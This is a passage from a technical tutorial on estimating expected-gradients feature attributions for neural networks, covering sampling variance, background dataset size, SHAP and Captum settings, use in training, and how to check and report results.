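| Each of the two baselines 50 times | Random | 0.020 |
| $(0,1)$ once, $(0,0)$ 99 times, lines weighted equally | Random | 0.015 |
| Each of the two baselines 50 times | One from each of 50 strata on each line | 0.0004 |

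Strata alone help little here because they balance the average effect of a position over the baselines, and in this example the position matters only for the baseline $(0,0)$. That baseline can still get too many low positions by chance, which throws off the estimate. With the steep path above, strata would eliminate the error, because exactly 10 of the 100 positions would land on the slope.

Using both baselines equally often removes $V_b$ and leaves $V_w/100$. For a larger background dataset of $N$ items, drawing $m$ items without replacement multiplies the between-baseline term by $(N - m)/(N - 1)$. This barely reduces the term when $m$ is a small part of $N$ and removes it when $m = N$. The last row of the table is unusually good because there are only two lines and the gradient changes evenly along them.

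The row with 99 calls for one baseline shows the benefit of concentrating calls where the noise is. Achara and colleagues similarly used four times as many positions for five difficult prompts. The same idea works along a line. On the steep path, one could put half of the draws in the first tenth and give each of those draws a smaller weight to compensate. This technique, called importance sampling, would cut the standard error from 0.3 to 0.1. It requires knowing roughly where the slope is steep, which may differ between baselines.

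Strata require choosing the number of calls in advance, but with a low-discrepancy sequence one can stop at any time, because each new point falls into a gap between earlier points. *Stochastic Quadrature Rules for Solving PDEs using Neural Networks* (2025) describes one such family, Sobol points, along with strata and importance sampling, as ways to reduce variance in numerical integration, though its application is differential equations rather than attributions. For EG, such a sequence is easy to use for the position, which is one number, but harder to use for baselines, since a stored set of photographs has no natural order. One could sort them by the model's output, but whether this helps depends on whether baselines with similar outputs also give similar attributions. Shifting the whole sequence by a random amount keeps the estimate unbiased.

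All these methods make the draws depend on each other, so the formula $s/\sqrt{n}$ is no longer correct and usually overstates the standard error. A simple alternative is to repeat the whole procedure, say, ten times with new random numbers and measure how much the results differ.

### Correcting for unlucky draws

A control variate corrects the estimate after sampling. Suppose each draw also provides a second quantity, $C$, whose exact average we know. If the sampled values of $C$ happen to be too high on average, and $Z$ tends to be high when $C$ is high, the estimate of $Z$ is probably too high as well. The corrected estimate is

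$$\bar{Z} - c\,\big(\bar{C} - \mathbb{E}[C]\big)$$

where the bars denote averages over the sample. The best value of $c$ is the covariance of $Z$ and $C$ divided by the variance of $C$. It leaves a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ of the original variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $Z$ and $C$.

The difference $x_i - x'_i$ is an obvious candidate for $C$ because it is already a factor of $Z$. Its average is $x_i$ minus the mean of feature $i$ in the background dataset, which can be computed without any gradient calls. In a linear model, $Z$ is proportional to this difference, so the correction removes all the noise.

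In the product example, $\rho^2$ is 0.6 for $x_2$, so the correction lowers its standard error at 100 calls from 0.032 to 0.020. The correction does nothing for $x_1$, because both baselines have $x_1 = 0$ and the difference is always 1. Using the difference in $x_2$ as the control for $x_1$ also gives a standard error of 0.020. One can use several controls at once, but each needs its own coefficient, and fitting many coefficients to a small sample adds noise. Estimating $c$ from the same draws also introduces a slight bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

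In *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) tested this approach on Shapley estimates, not on EG. Their control is the Shapley value of a simpler model that approximates the original near the input. The leading term of that Shapley value is the slope at the input times $x_i - \mu_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean. They explained 40 inputs from each of five datasets, repeating every estimate 50 times with and without the control.

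The version closest to EG fills in absent features independently of the present ones. For neural networks, using ordinary Shapley sampling, it reduced the variance of the leading features by 76 per cent on breast cancer data, 55 per cent on German credit data, and between 4 and 9 per cent on the other three datasets. Goldwasser and Hooker suspect that the networks' steep gradients make the approximation poor. In EG, the coefficient $c$ is fitted to gradients along the actual lines, so it doesn't depend on the slope at the input. The correction still requires $Z$ to be roughly proportional to the control, and a steep path would violate that too. The correction is worth trying because it takes almost no extra computation, but the gain may be small.

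### Background size and number of draws

So far, $D$ was something one could sample from at will. Usually a background dataset of $N$ stored items stands in for it, and the estimate uses $n$ draws from those items. If the items are a random sample from $D$, their exact average differs from the true one with a variance of $V_b/N$. More draws can't reduce this error. Drawing with replacement adds sampling noise of about $(V_b + V_w)/n$, so the total is

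$$\mathrm{Var} \approx \frac{V_b}{N} + \frac{V_b + V_w}{n}$$

Going through the dataset in complete passes, without replacement, gives $V_b/N + V_w/n$ instead. This is the earlier formula with $m = N$ baselines and one position per pass. For the product example, the standard errors are:

| Stored items $N$ | Gradient calls $n$ | With replacement | Complete passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.041 | 0.032 |
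| 100 | 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.010 |

With 100 stored items, raising the number of gradient calls from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the error by almost nothing. Storing 1,000 items and still using 1,000 calls more than halves it. Storing more items takes more memory but no extra gradient calls, so there is little reason to use a small background dataset for EG when additional suitable data are available.

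Advice to keep the background to around 100 items often comes from methods that run the model on every stored item for every explanation. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, note that the computation needed for the SHAP explanations they studied grows in proportion to the size of the background. The computation needed for EG depends on $n$ instead.

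The error $V_b/N$ disappears if the stored items are the whole distribution you want to compare against. For example, a bank that wants to compare an applicant with the 300 people it approved last month has all 300 on file, so only the noise from the draws remains.

### Choosing representative baselines

Someone whose gradient budget allows only a few baselines can choose them more carefully than by random draw. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, use kernel thinning, an algorithm that selects a small subset whose distribution closely matches that of the full dataset. For many smooth functions, it keeps the average over the subset close to the average over the full data. EG is an average over baselines, so if the attributions change smoothly from one baseline to another, the subset should give nearly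 the same result as the full dataset.

They trained neural networks on 18 datasets and computed EG from subsets of about √n samples, where n is the dataset's size. They then measured the average error against attributions from the full validation set, truncated for the largest datasets, and repeated the selection 33 times. Compared with random subsets of the same size, kernel thinning reduced the error by 35 per cent on MNIST, 40 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 21 per cent on CIFAR-10.

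Baniecki and colleagues report that random sampling typically needs two to three times as many baselines to match this. By the square-root rule, the three error reductions are equivalent to using 2.4, 2.8 and 1.6 times as many baselines. Selecting 128 items from 20,000 took less than a second on an ordinary processor. Clustering the data and keeping one central item per cluster tended to give larger errors than thinning. If each central item counts equally, a small cluster gets as much weight as a large one.

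These experiments used 50 positions on every line, which removes most of the within-path noise. With one position per baseline, that noise would remain, so thinning would help less. If thinning reduced the between-baseline error in the product example by 35 per cent, the total standard error at 100 calls would fall by 19 per cent, from 0.032 to 0.026.

### Measurements on real and synthetic data

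The most detailed measurements of background size come from Yuan and colleagues. They trained a small neural network to predict deaths in intensive care from 21 variables, using records of 44,918 hospital admissions. They then drew background datasets of 100 to 1,000 records, 100 times for each size, and explained the predictions for 13,476 other admissions. Their method was DeepSHAP, which doesn't sample positions, so the differences between runs show only the effect of the background. The table gives the variance of each variable's absolute attributions between runs, summed over all explained admissions:

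| Variable | 100 records | 500 records | 1,000 records | Reduction from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platelet count | 325.3 | 49.5 | 23.2 | 14-fold |
| Age | 153.3 | 22.2 | 11.2 | 14-fold |
| Sodium | 60.2 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 23-fold |
| Heart rate | 26.7 | 8.9 | 5.2 | 5-fold |

In theory, the variance should fall tenfold. The results have the right order of magnitude but vary a lot between variables, perhaps because a few extreme records had a large influence. The figure for age, spread over the 13,476 admissions, means a standard deviation of about 0.11 per admission with 100 records and 0.03 with 1,000. The model's output is a probability, so with 100 records, the attribution to age could easily rise or fall by ten percentage points from one run to the next.

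Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by total absolute attribution, divided each ranking into quarters, and used two scores to compare rankings between runs. The Jaccard index measures whether a quarter contains the same variables in two runs. The other score, adapted from the BLEU score for machine translation, measures whether neighbouring variables keep their order. Both equal 1 for identical rankings.

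| Part of the ranking | Same variables, 100 records | Same variables, 1,000 records | Same order, 100 records | Same order, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 0.903 | 0.936 | 0.478 | 0.657 |
| Second quarter | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.269 | 0.476 |
| Third quarter | 0.832 | 0.911 | 0.360 | 0.624 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.950 | 0.993 | 0.619 | 0.818 |
| *Average* | *0.868* | *0.924* | *0.432* | *0.644* |

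With 100 records, the runs largely agree on which variables rank near the top but not on their exact order, which still varies with 1,000 records. The order score also makes agreement look stronger than it is, because it takes a fourth root. If only one of four neighbouring pairs is preserved, the score is 0.71 rather than 0.25.

They conclude that SHAP is more reliable for the most and least important variables than for those in between. Part of this pattern comes from how they measured it, because a variable can move either up or down out of a middle quarter of the importance ranking, but in only one direction out of the top or bottom quarter.

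Erion and colleagues needed fewer samples in a test of EG itself. They explained 1,000 inputs from a synthetic dataset with 60 features and compared the attributions with those from 1,000 background samples. The attributions had largely converged after 100 to 200 samples, so they used 200 in their benchmarks. But this was an easy case, because their network had to predict a linear function of the features, and a network that learns such a function well has almost no within-path variance.

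A common rule of thumb, which Baniecki and colleagues also give, is that 100 samples bring the relative error to 10 per cent and 10,000 bring it to 1 per cent. This assumes that the standard deviation of one draw is about as large as the attribution. In the product example it is less than half the attribution, so 19 samples are enough for 10 per cent. On the steep path it is three times the attribution, and the same accuracy takes 900 samples.

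### Rankings settle before values

The number of samples needed also depends on whether the attribution values matter or only their order. In the product example, a draw from the baseline $(0,0)$ gives both features the same value, $\alpha$, while a draw from $(0,1)$ gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. So $x_1$ correctly ranks first as soon as a single draw uses $(0,1)$. With ten draws, the probability that none uses $(0,1)$ is only 1 in 1,024, but the standard error of the attribution of $x_1$ is still 0.10.

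Achara and colleagues observed the same thing in a language model. On their four synthetic questions, they used training prompts as baselines and compared attributions from runs with different numbers of samples. The token rankings were almost identical, with a median correlation of 0.995. But the attributions themselves differed by 16 per cent (the distance between the two sets relative to their size) and missed the correct sum by 0.065. Both errors exceeded the researchers' limits of 10 per cent and 0.01, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the values are accurate.

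Rankings can need many samples too, especially when many features have similar attributions. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, attributions from one set of 1,024 reference prompts with 1,024 samples failed the researchers' ranking checks, but the average of three such sets passed. By the square-root rule, tripling the sample should reduce the error by 42 per cent. However, one check compared the average of all three sets with averages of two of them. Because these averages share most of their data, they typically differ by only half as much as two independent averages of three sets would.

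Global rankings combine the attributions of many explained inputs, so they also depend on how many inputs are explained. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) computed global SHAP rankings from 50, 100 and 300 explained inputs and compared them with rankings from up to 600. The rankings were already stable at the small sizes. A small background dataset can still make them unreliable, because explanations that use the same background all share its error, and averaging over more explained inputs can't remove it. The rankings of Yuan and colleagues combined more than 13,000 explanations and still changed from one background to the next.

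## Running it: procedure, software settings and use in training

Once we have a baseline distribution and a gradient budget, we can write the sampling in about a dozen lines of code. The result also depends on which model output we differentiate and, if we use existing software, on settings that are easy to overlook.

### The procedure

1. Choose the output to explain. It must be a single number for each input, called $F$ here.
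2. Switch the network to evaluation mode. This turns off dropout, which disables random units during training, and stops batch normalisation from making one input's output depend on the others in its batch.
3. Fix the background dataset and preprocess it exactly as the network's inputs.
4. Draw baselines and positions, compute the gradients in batches, and update a running mean and variance for each feature.

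In pseudocode, with `x` as the explained input and `B` as the number of draws per batch:

```
n = 0; mean = 0; M2 = 0         # mean and M2 have one entry per feature
repeat until n reaches the budget:
    b = B random items from the background dataset
    a = B random positions between 0 and 1
    p = b + a * (x - b)         # one point per pair
    g = gradients of F at p     # one batched computation
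    for each z in g * (x - b):
        n = n + 1
        d = z - mean
        mean = mean + d / n
        M2 = M2 + d * (z - mean)
attribution = mean
standard error = sqrt(M2 / (n - 1) / n)
```

Differentiating the sum of $F$ over the `B` points gives all `B` gradients at once, because in evaluation mode each point affects only its own term. The batch size changes the speed and memory use but not the quantity being estimated.

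`M2` is the sum of squared deviations from the mean. Updating it after each draw avoids storing all the draws, which would take about 30 million numbers for 200 draws on a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph. A simpler formula, the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, can lose precision because it may subtract two nearly equal numbers.

### Logit, probability or difference of logits

A classifier usually computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Attributions for a logit and for a probability can rank the features differently.

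Suppose a network has two classes with the logits $z_A = x_1 + x_3$ and $z_B = x_3 - x_2$. The input is $(1, 1, 4)$, and the baselines are $(6, 1, 0)$ and $(1, -2, 0)$, equally likely. The exact expected gradients are:

| Output explained | Value at the input | Average over baselines | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 0 | +4 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | 2 | 3 | −2.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
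| Probability of A | 0.88 | 0.63 | −0.06 | +0.31 | 0 |

The feature with the largest attribution is different for each output. For the logit of A it is $x_3$, even though $x_3$ raises both logits equally and so never affects the prediction. Subtracting one logit from the other cancels this effect, and $x_1$ then has the largest attribution.

For the probability, $x_2$ ranks first. Compared with the first baseline, $x_1$ lowers the logit difference from 7 to 2, but the probability only falls from 0.999 to 0.88. Compared with the second baseline, $x_2$ raises the logit difference from −1 to 2, and the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.88. The sign of the total attribution also depends on which output is explained, because the input's logit difference is below the baseline average but its probability is above the baseline average.

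The difference between two logits is a suitable output to attribute when the question is why the network favours one class over another. A probability makes more sense when a decision depends on a probability threshold, but it often changes steeply over a short part of the line between the baseline and the input, and then the estimate needs more draws. A single logit is harder to interpret in a classifier with several classes, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the predictions.

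Users can easily explain the wrong output by accident. SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* uses a version of the image classifier VGG16 that returns logits. The usual Keras version returns probabilities, so nearly identical code produces attributions for probabilities instead.

When the output of interest is a sum of several outputs, Captum recommends wrapping the model in a function that returns the sum. The same approach works for the difference between two logits. One can also compute attributions for each logit and subtract them. By linearity, the two approaches agree exactly if they use the same draws. If each logit's attributions use separate draws, the difference contains the noise of both estimates.

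### Two implementations

SHAP implements expected gradients as `GradientExplainer`, and Captum implements it as `GradientShap`. With their default settings, both draw a random baseline and one random position for each gradient, but they differ in other ways:

| | SHAP `GradientExplainer` | Captum `GradientShap` |
|---|---|---|
| Draws per input | 200 | 5 |
| Noise added to the input | `local_smoothing`, off by default | `stdevs`, off by default |
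| Points processed together | 50 | All draws for all inputs |
| Variance | On request | Not returned |
| Completeness error | Not returned | On request, for each draw |
| Choice of output | All outputs, or the top few | One target output per input |

The number of draws is the most important setting. In the earlier example with $f = x_1 x_2$ and two baselines, the attribution of $x_1$ is 0.75, with a standard error of 0.02 at SHAP's default number of draws and 0.14 at Captum's default of five. Five draws are enough to check that the code runs, but rarely enough for an explanation.

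Raising the number of draws in Captum can exhaust memory, because Captum processes all the draws together by default and `GradientShap` has no setting to split them up. With 32 photographs and 200 draws each, it processes 6,400 images at once. One can instead call `GradientShap` 40 times with five draws each and average the results. The spread of the 40 results also gives a standard error, which `GradientShap` doesn't otherwise provide.

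SHAP can return variances, but its documentation does not define them. In at least some releases, the code divides the variance of the draws by $\sqrt{n}$, although the variance of a mean of $n$ independent draws requires division by $n$. With 200 draws, the reported variance is then 14 times too large, and a standard error calculated from it is almost four times too large. Users can check their installed version by quadrupling the number of draws. The reported variance should fall to about a quarter if the code divides by $n$, but only to about half if it divides by $\sqrt{n}$.

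Captum also accepts a function that generates baselines from the inputs, which is convenient for shuffled DNA. However, it calls this function once for the whole batch and draws baselines from everything the function returns, so if the batch contains several sequences, it may compare one sequence with shuffles of another. Explaining one sequence per call avoids this.

Reproducing a result in Captum requires setting two random seeds, because Captum draws the positions with NumPy and the input noise with PyTorch. In SHAP, a single seed, `rseed`, covers the whole calculation.

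### What input noise changes

Both libraries can add Gaussian noise to the explained input, an idea borrowed from SmoothGrad. SHAP's notebook suggests that this gives smoother attributions that better capture correlated regions of an image. In SHAP's sampling loop, each draw replaces $x$ with a noisy copy $x + \varepsilon$, both in the point where it takes the gradient and in the difference from the baseline. Captum does the same. The average then estimates

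$$\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\varepsilon}\big[\mathrm{EG}_i(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

which is the average explanation of many noisy inputs. The attributions sum to the average output over the noisy copies minus the average output over the baselines. With $f(x) = x^2$, the input 3, the baseline 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the attribution is 10, although the output at the input is only 9. In a linear model the noise doesn't change the expected attributions, but it makes every draw more variable.

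The introductory example in Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* shows how large the effect can be. It explains a small network with three features, first with integrated gradients from a zero baseline, then with `GradientShap`, using four draws, baselines very close to zero and noise with a standard deviation of 0.09. For the first input, the results are:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
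|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.59 | −1.55 | −1.01 |
| `GradientShap` with noise | −0.15 | −1.62 | −1.58 |

The network's weights explain part of the difference. One hidden unit switches on when feature 3 is larger than feature 1. In this input, feature 1 is 0.296 and feature 3 is 0.252, so the unit is off, but the noise switches it on in about 36 per cent of draws. Whenever it is on, feature 1 gets no credit. With unlimited draws, feature 1 would get about −0.42 with the noise and −0.59 without it. The rest of the gap, from −0.42 to −0.15, is sampling error from using only four draws.

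Anyone who copies this example also copies its noise setting. Leaving the noise off is safer unless the question is about a neighbourhood of inputs. If the noise is on, its scale has to suit the features, because 0.09 is a small change for a pixel scaled from 0 to 255 but a large one for a pixel scaled from 0 to 1.

### Captum's convergence deltas

Captum can return a "convergence delta" for each draw, which is the difference between the sum of that draw's attributions and the change in output from its baseline to the input. For integrated gradients, a large delta means the calculation used too few steps. For `GradientShap`, individual deltas can be large even when the average attributions are correct.

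Let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at position $\alpha$ on the line from the baseline to the input. By the chain rule, the attributions from a single draw sum to the slope $g'(\alpha)$ at the random position, so without input noise the delta is

$$\delta = g'(\alpha) - \big(g(1) - g(0)\big)$$

The term in brackets is the average slope over the whole line, so the delta is the slope at one position minus that average. For $f = x_1 x_2$, the input $(1, 2)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, the output along the line is $2\alpha^2$, and $\delta = 4\alpha - 2$. The delta ranges from −2 to +2 and is zero only at $\alpha = 0.5$, but it averages to zero over all positions.

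Captum therefore suggests averaging the deltas for each input. Even the average doesn't show whether the baselines drawn are representative of $D$, because every draw is compared with the output at its own baseline. In a linear model, for example, the slope is constant, so all the deltas are zero even if the five baselines drawn are very unrepresentative.

The introductory example has the same weakness. Its eight deltas, four for each of two inputs, are all at most 0.041 in absolute value, yet feature 1's attribution is −0.15, far from both −0.59 and −0.42. The deltas are small because the network's hidden units have no bias terms, so its output changes at a constant rate along any line from zero.

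### Text and other discrete inputs

A language model receives text as numbered tokens, which are words or parts of words. The numbers are only labels, so token 700 may have nothing to do with tokens 500 and 900, even though it is halfway between them. The model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding, and expected gradients can use these vectors as its inputs.

For a text model, the user can write a function that takes embeddings and runs the rest of the model, so that the software mixes vectors instead of token numbers. Captum's version of `GradientShap` for inner layers doesn't avoid the problem, because it applies the same mixing function as the ordinary version to the model's original inputs. If those inputs are token numbers, it still mixes token numbers. Interpreto's *Gradient Shap* is designed for text models and takes the model and its tokenizer, the program that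 splits text into tokens.

The baseline text must have as many tokens as the input, with padding if necessary. Each token gets one attribution for every number in its embedding, often hundreds or thousands. Adding these up gives the token's attribution and preserves completeness. Interpreto mentions a norm as one way to combine the values for VarGrad, a related method, but a norm loses the sign. If a token's values are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, their sum is 0.3 and their Euclidean norm is 0.59.

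Points between two embeddings usually don't correspond to any token. The average of the vectors for "excellent" and "terrible" isn't the vector for "mediocre", and the model never received that average in training. Completeness still holds, because the output changes smoothly along the line even where the points match no token. But the gradients at these points determine how the total is divided among the inputs, and drawing more samples won't make them more meaningful. Baseline Shapley avoids this problem by swapping whole tokens, although the swaps create unnatural sentences.

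### One baseline per example in training

Training with an attribution penalty uses the same estimator, but $k$, the number of baselines drawn for each input at each step, can be as low as 1. Erion and colleagues avoid loading extra data by using the other inputs in the minibatch, the small group of examples processed at each step, as baselines. If a minibatch contains inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, shifting it by one place pairs them with baselines 4, 1, 2 and 3. A second shift gives each input another baseline. The batch size must be larger than $k$, or inputs would eventually be paired with themselves.

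The shifted inputs are random draws from the training data only if the minibatches are random. If the data were sorted by hospital, each patient would mostly be compared with patients from the same hospital. The PyTorch code in Erion and colleagues' suinleelab repository takes a separate background dataset instead. They recommend using the full training set as the background. For classifiers, they recommend computing attributions for the true class, which takes less computation than doing so for every class.

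The noise from single draws largely averages out over the steps of training. On the steep path from the earlier example, one draw in ten gives an attribution of 10 and the rest give 0. Over 100 passes through the training data, about ten of an input's 100 draws land on the slope.

However, this averaging doesn't remove all the effects of noise, because most penalties aren't linear in the attributions. If the penalty is the square of an attribution, its expected value with $k$ independent draws is

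$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{EG}}_i^{\,2}\big] = \mathrm{EG}_i^2 + \frac{V_b + V_w}{k}$$

where $V_b$ and $V_w$ are the between-baseline and within-path variances. In the example where the attribution of $x_1$ is 0.75, the exact penalty is 0.56, but with $k = 1$ it averages 0.67. Training for longer doesn't remove the extra term. The penalty therefore also discourages attributions that vary between baselines or along the path. This may be harmless or even useful, and a feature that the network ignores still has a penalty of zero. For a squared penalty, multiplying two independent estimates instead of squaring one removes the extra term, at the price of a second gradient call.

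An explanation of a single prediction has no later training steps to average over, so one draw on the steep path would give 0 or 10, never the correct value of 1.

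## Checking the result and reporting it

A finished attribution can have three problems. The estimate may still contain a lot of sampling noise, it may misrepresent the model, or it may accurately answer a different question from the one intended. Each problem needs its own check, because an estimate can converge to many decimal places even when the baselines are the wrong patients.

### The completeness gap

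With unlimited draws, the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. The completeness gap is the amount by which a finite estimate misses this sum:

$$\Delta = \left|\sum_i \widehat{\mathrm{EG}}_i(x) - \Big(f(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(b_j)\Big)\right|$$

Here $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are the items in the background dataset. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) gives a general version for methods whose paths start and end at distributions. Computing the average output takes $N$ ordinary model evaluations, and the result can be reused for every input explained against the same background.

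The average should cover the whole background dataset, because a gap measured only against the drawn baselines has the same weakness as Captum's convergence deltas. In the lending example, suppose five drawn baselines have an average score of 1.5, while the average over the whole background is 0.5. The gap is 1 when measured against the whole background, but 0 when measured against the five baselines.

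*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests judging whether the gap is acceptable by comparing it with the size of the output. This can be too lenient. If the output is 0.70 and the average output over the baselines is 0.68, a gap of 0.02 is only 3 per cent of the output but as large as the whole difference to be explained.

It is better to judge the gap by the spread of the draws. Each draw gives one sum of the products over all features. The standard deviation of these sums, divided by $\sqrt{n}$, is the typical size of the gap. For $f = x_1 x_2$ with the input $(1,1)$ and the baselines $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the typical gap is 0.04 at 100 draws. A gap of 0.03 is unremarkable there, but a gap of 0.2 suggests a mistake, such as leaving dropout on or preprocessing the background differently from the input. Four times as many draws should halve the typical gap, so a large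 gap that stays the same probably has a cause other than too few draws.

The gap also needs checking for each input, because a small median can hide some bad explanations. On a biological dataset with 6,941 features, *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports a median gap of 0.003 for ordinary IG, but the largest gap was about 200,000 times the smallest. The causal variant's median gap was about 20 times larger, which the paper explains by an extra numerical approximation, not by worse attributions.

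### A correct sum with the wrong split

In the same two-baseline example, the exact attributions are 3/4 and 1/4. The model outputs 0 at both baselines, so the attributions should sum to 1 whichever baselines one draws.

Suppose someone draws five baselines and computes exact integrated gradients from each. There is a 1 in 32 chance that all five are $(0,0)$, in which case the estimate is 1/2 for each feature. The two estimates sum to 1, so the completeness gap is exactly zero, although both are off by 1/4. The standard errors are also zero, because identical baselines give identical results. A second run with a different random seed would probably expose the problem, since it has a 31 in 32 chance of including the other baseline.

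The gap checks only the sum of the attributions, and a photograph has thousands of them, whose errors can cancel. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, call the completeness check trivial for methods that satisfy completeness as an axiom. The check can find numerical errors in EG, but passing it is no evidence that EG explains the model well.

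### Reading standard errors and repeated runs

A standard error for each feature shows which attributions need more draws. If the 95 per cent interval (the attribution plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) includes zero, the run has not established whether the feature raises or lowers the output relative to the average, though the feature may still be important. With 60 features, about three of these intervals will miss the true value even if the calculation is correct.

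A claim that one feature ranks above another should be based on the standard error of the difference between their attributions. Both attributions use the same draws, so their errors are related. The safest approach is to subtract one feature's product from the other's within each draw, then compute the standard error from those differences. In the two-baseline example, 100 draws give a difference of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.05, which is enough to establish the order.

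Repeating the calculation with, say, ten seeds can reveal problems that may not show up in a single run. If the background dataset is a sample from a larger population, each run should also draw a new background sample. Otherwise all the runs share the same background error and look more consistent than they should.

Whether repeated runs appear to agree depends on the measure used to compare them. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* repeated SHAP explanations with five seeds and 100 background items, keeping the model and input fixed. The runs looked stable on every dataset when measured by the distance between attribution vectors. But for a neural network trained on one of the credit datasets, the most important feature differed between two runs 43 per cent of the time. When several attributions are close together, a small change in values is enough to reorder them. The experiments used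 Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP, so the percentages don't apply to EG, but the ranking can change between runs with any sampled attribution.

Runs can agree with each other without estimating the intended quantity. In the same study, summarising the background with k-means made the runs much more consistent but often moved their explanations away from the one based on the full background. For a decision tree on the credit data, 89 per cent of the k-means explanations differed from the full-background version by more than the study's threshold for the top three features, compared with 6 per cent of the explanations that used random backgrounds.

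A correlation over the full ranking can also be a poor guide to how stable the top features are. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained models to predict whether medical supplies travel by air or by land and sea. They retrained each model 20 times and compared the SHAP rankings of all 47 features. Logistic regression had the most stable full ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, against 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree-based models, but the tree-based models had the most stable top fives. Their correlations were lower because their many unimportant features changed places near the bottom of the ranking, where the order wouldn't affect a reader's decisions.

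Two rankings can also correlate strongly but have different top features. Rankings from different kinds of model had correlations between 0.83 and 0.98, mostly because the same features hardly mattered in each model. Their top fives had an average Jaccard index of only 0.44, about the same as two lists that share three of their five features. If an explanation shows readers five features, the overlap of the top five is more useful than the correlation.

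### Variation from retraining

If the claim is about one particular network, only the sampling noise counts as error, so it is enough to repeat the attribution with different sampling seeds. If the claim is about the world, for example that a measurement predicts cancer, the attribution should also stay similar when the model is retrained.

Correlated features often fail this test. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared SHAP rankings from 50 models trained on breast cancer data. Two measurements of tumour cells, the worst perimeter and the worst area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed between models 48 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Each ranking can be faithful to its own model, but an order published from a single model depends partly on the training seed.

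Averaging over baselines seems to help somewhat. In *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), a study of models that read people's genetic variants, EG scored 0.68 for stability across seeds and IG scored 0.52. IG draws nothing at random, so the seeds must have changed something besides EG's sampling, such as the trained model or the baseline. The ranks of the top 100 variants also had a variance across baselines of 21,300 with EG and 68,400 with IG, which means a variant typically moved by about 146 places with EG and 262 with IG (the square roots of the variances). Even 146 places is too many for a laboratory that wants to follow up the top 100.

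### Early benchmarks on synthetic data

Testing whether attributions reflect the model is harder because the correct attributions are usually unknown. Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients using 18 scores from the SHAP software. Their linear prediction task included groups of three features with correlations of 0.99, and they trained on 900 samples and tested on 100.

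Each score ranks the features by attribution, masks them in order and measures the effect on the model. The scores differ in whether they keep or remove the top features, whether they use positive, negative or absolute attributions, and whether they replace a masked value with the mean, a value from another sample or an estimate based on the other features. These choices give $2 \times 3 \times 3 = 18$ scores.

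| Method | Keep positive, mean masking | Keep absolute, mean masking |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 3.731 | 0.906 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.667 | 0.905 |
| Plain gradients | 0.096 | 0.838 |
| Random ranking | 0.033 | 0.593 |

Higher scores are better. IG ranked highest on one score, by only 0.920 to 0.919. Plain gradients do badly on the first score because a linear function has the same gradient for every input, so the gradient can't show whether a particular value raised or lowered the output. They do much better when the score ignores signs.

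EG's small lead over IG is expected on a linear task, where EG nearly equals IG from the mean input. In a second dataset with independent features, each feature had a mean of zero, so the usual all-zeros baseline would be the mean input. EG was first or tied on all 18 scores for that dataset, again by small margins. These benchmarks, now mainly of historical interest, show that EG works on an easy problem, but not how it behaves on strongly nonlinear models, where averaging over baselines should matter most.

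### Planting a feature the model must use

One way to get a ground truth for checking attributions is to build it into the data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* does this by altering MNIST digits so that the brightness of the top left corner reveals the label. For the digit $y$, the brightness is $255 \times y/9$, so the patch is black for a 0, dark grey for a 4 and white for a 9. The network reached over 99 per cent accuracy. EG highlighted the corner, and removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it.

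That last step matters because a network may not use a planted clue if the ordinary features are good enough, and a low attribution for the patch would then be correct.

The patch is black for the digit 0, so IG with a black baseline would give it zero attribution (baseline blindness) and fail this test. EG compares the patch with the lighter patches of other digits, so it can attribute some of the output to it.

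Sarpong and Commey describe a similar protocol for text, in which researchers plant words that reveal the label and check whether the method ranks those words near the top. This test detects gross failures of the method or the code. It doesn't validate an explanation of a different network, which may use evidence spread over many features.

Another common check replaces the network's weights with random ones. If the attributions hardly change, they can't depend much on what the network learned. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, and even a failure needs careful interpretation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also describes a dataset of digits covered in scattered noise whose brightness encodes the label. EG produced the same kind of map for an accurate network and a random one because the data was designed to have this effect.

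The factor $x_i - x'_i$ can also carry the outline of the input into the map, whatever the weights are. This may be why EG maps still roughly showed the digit when Shih and colleagues randomised a classifier. Comparing signed attributions numerically is better than judging whether two maps look alike.

### Deletion tests depend on the fill-in value

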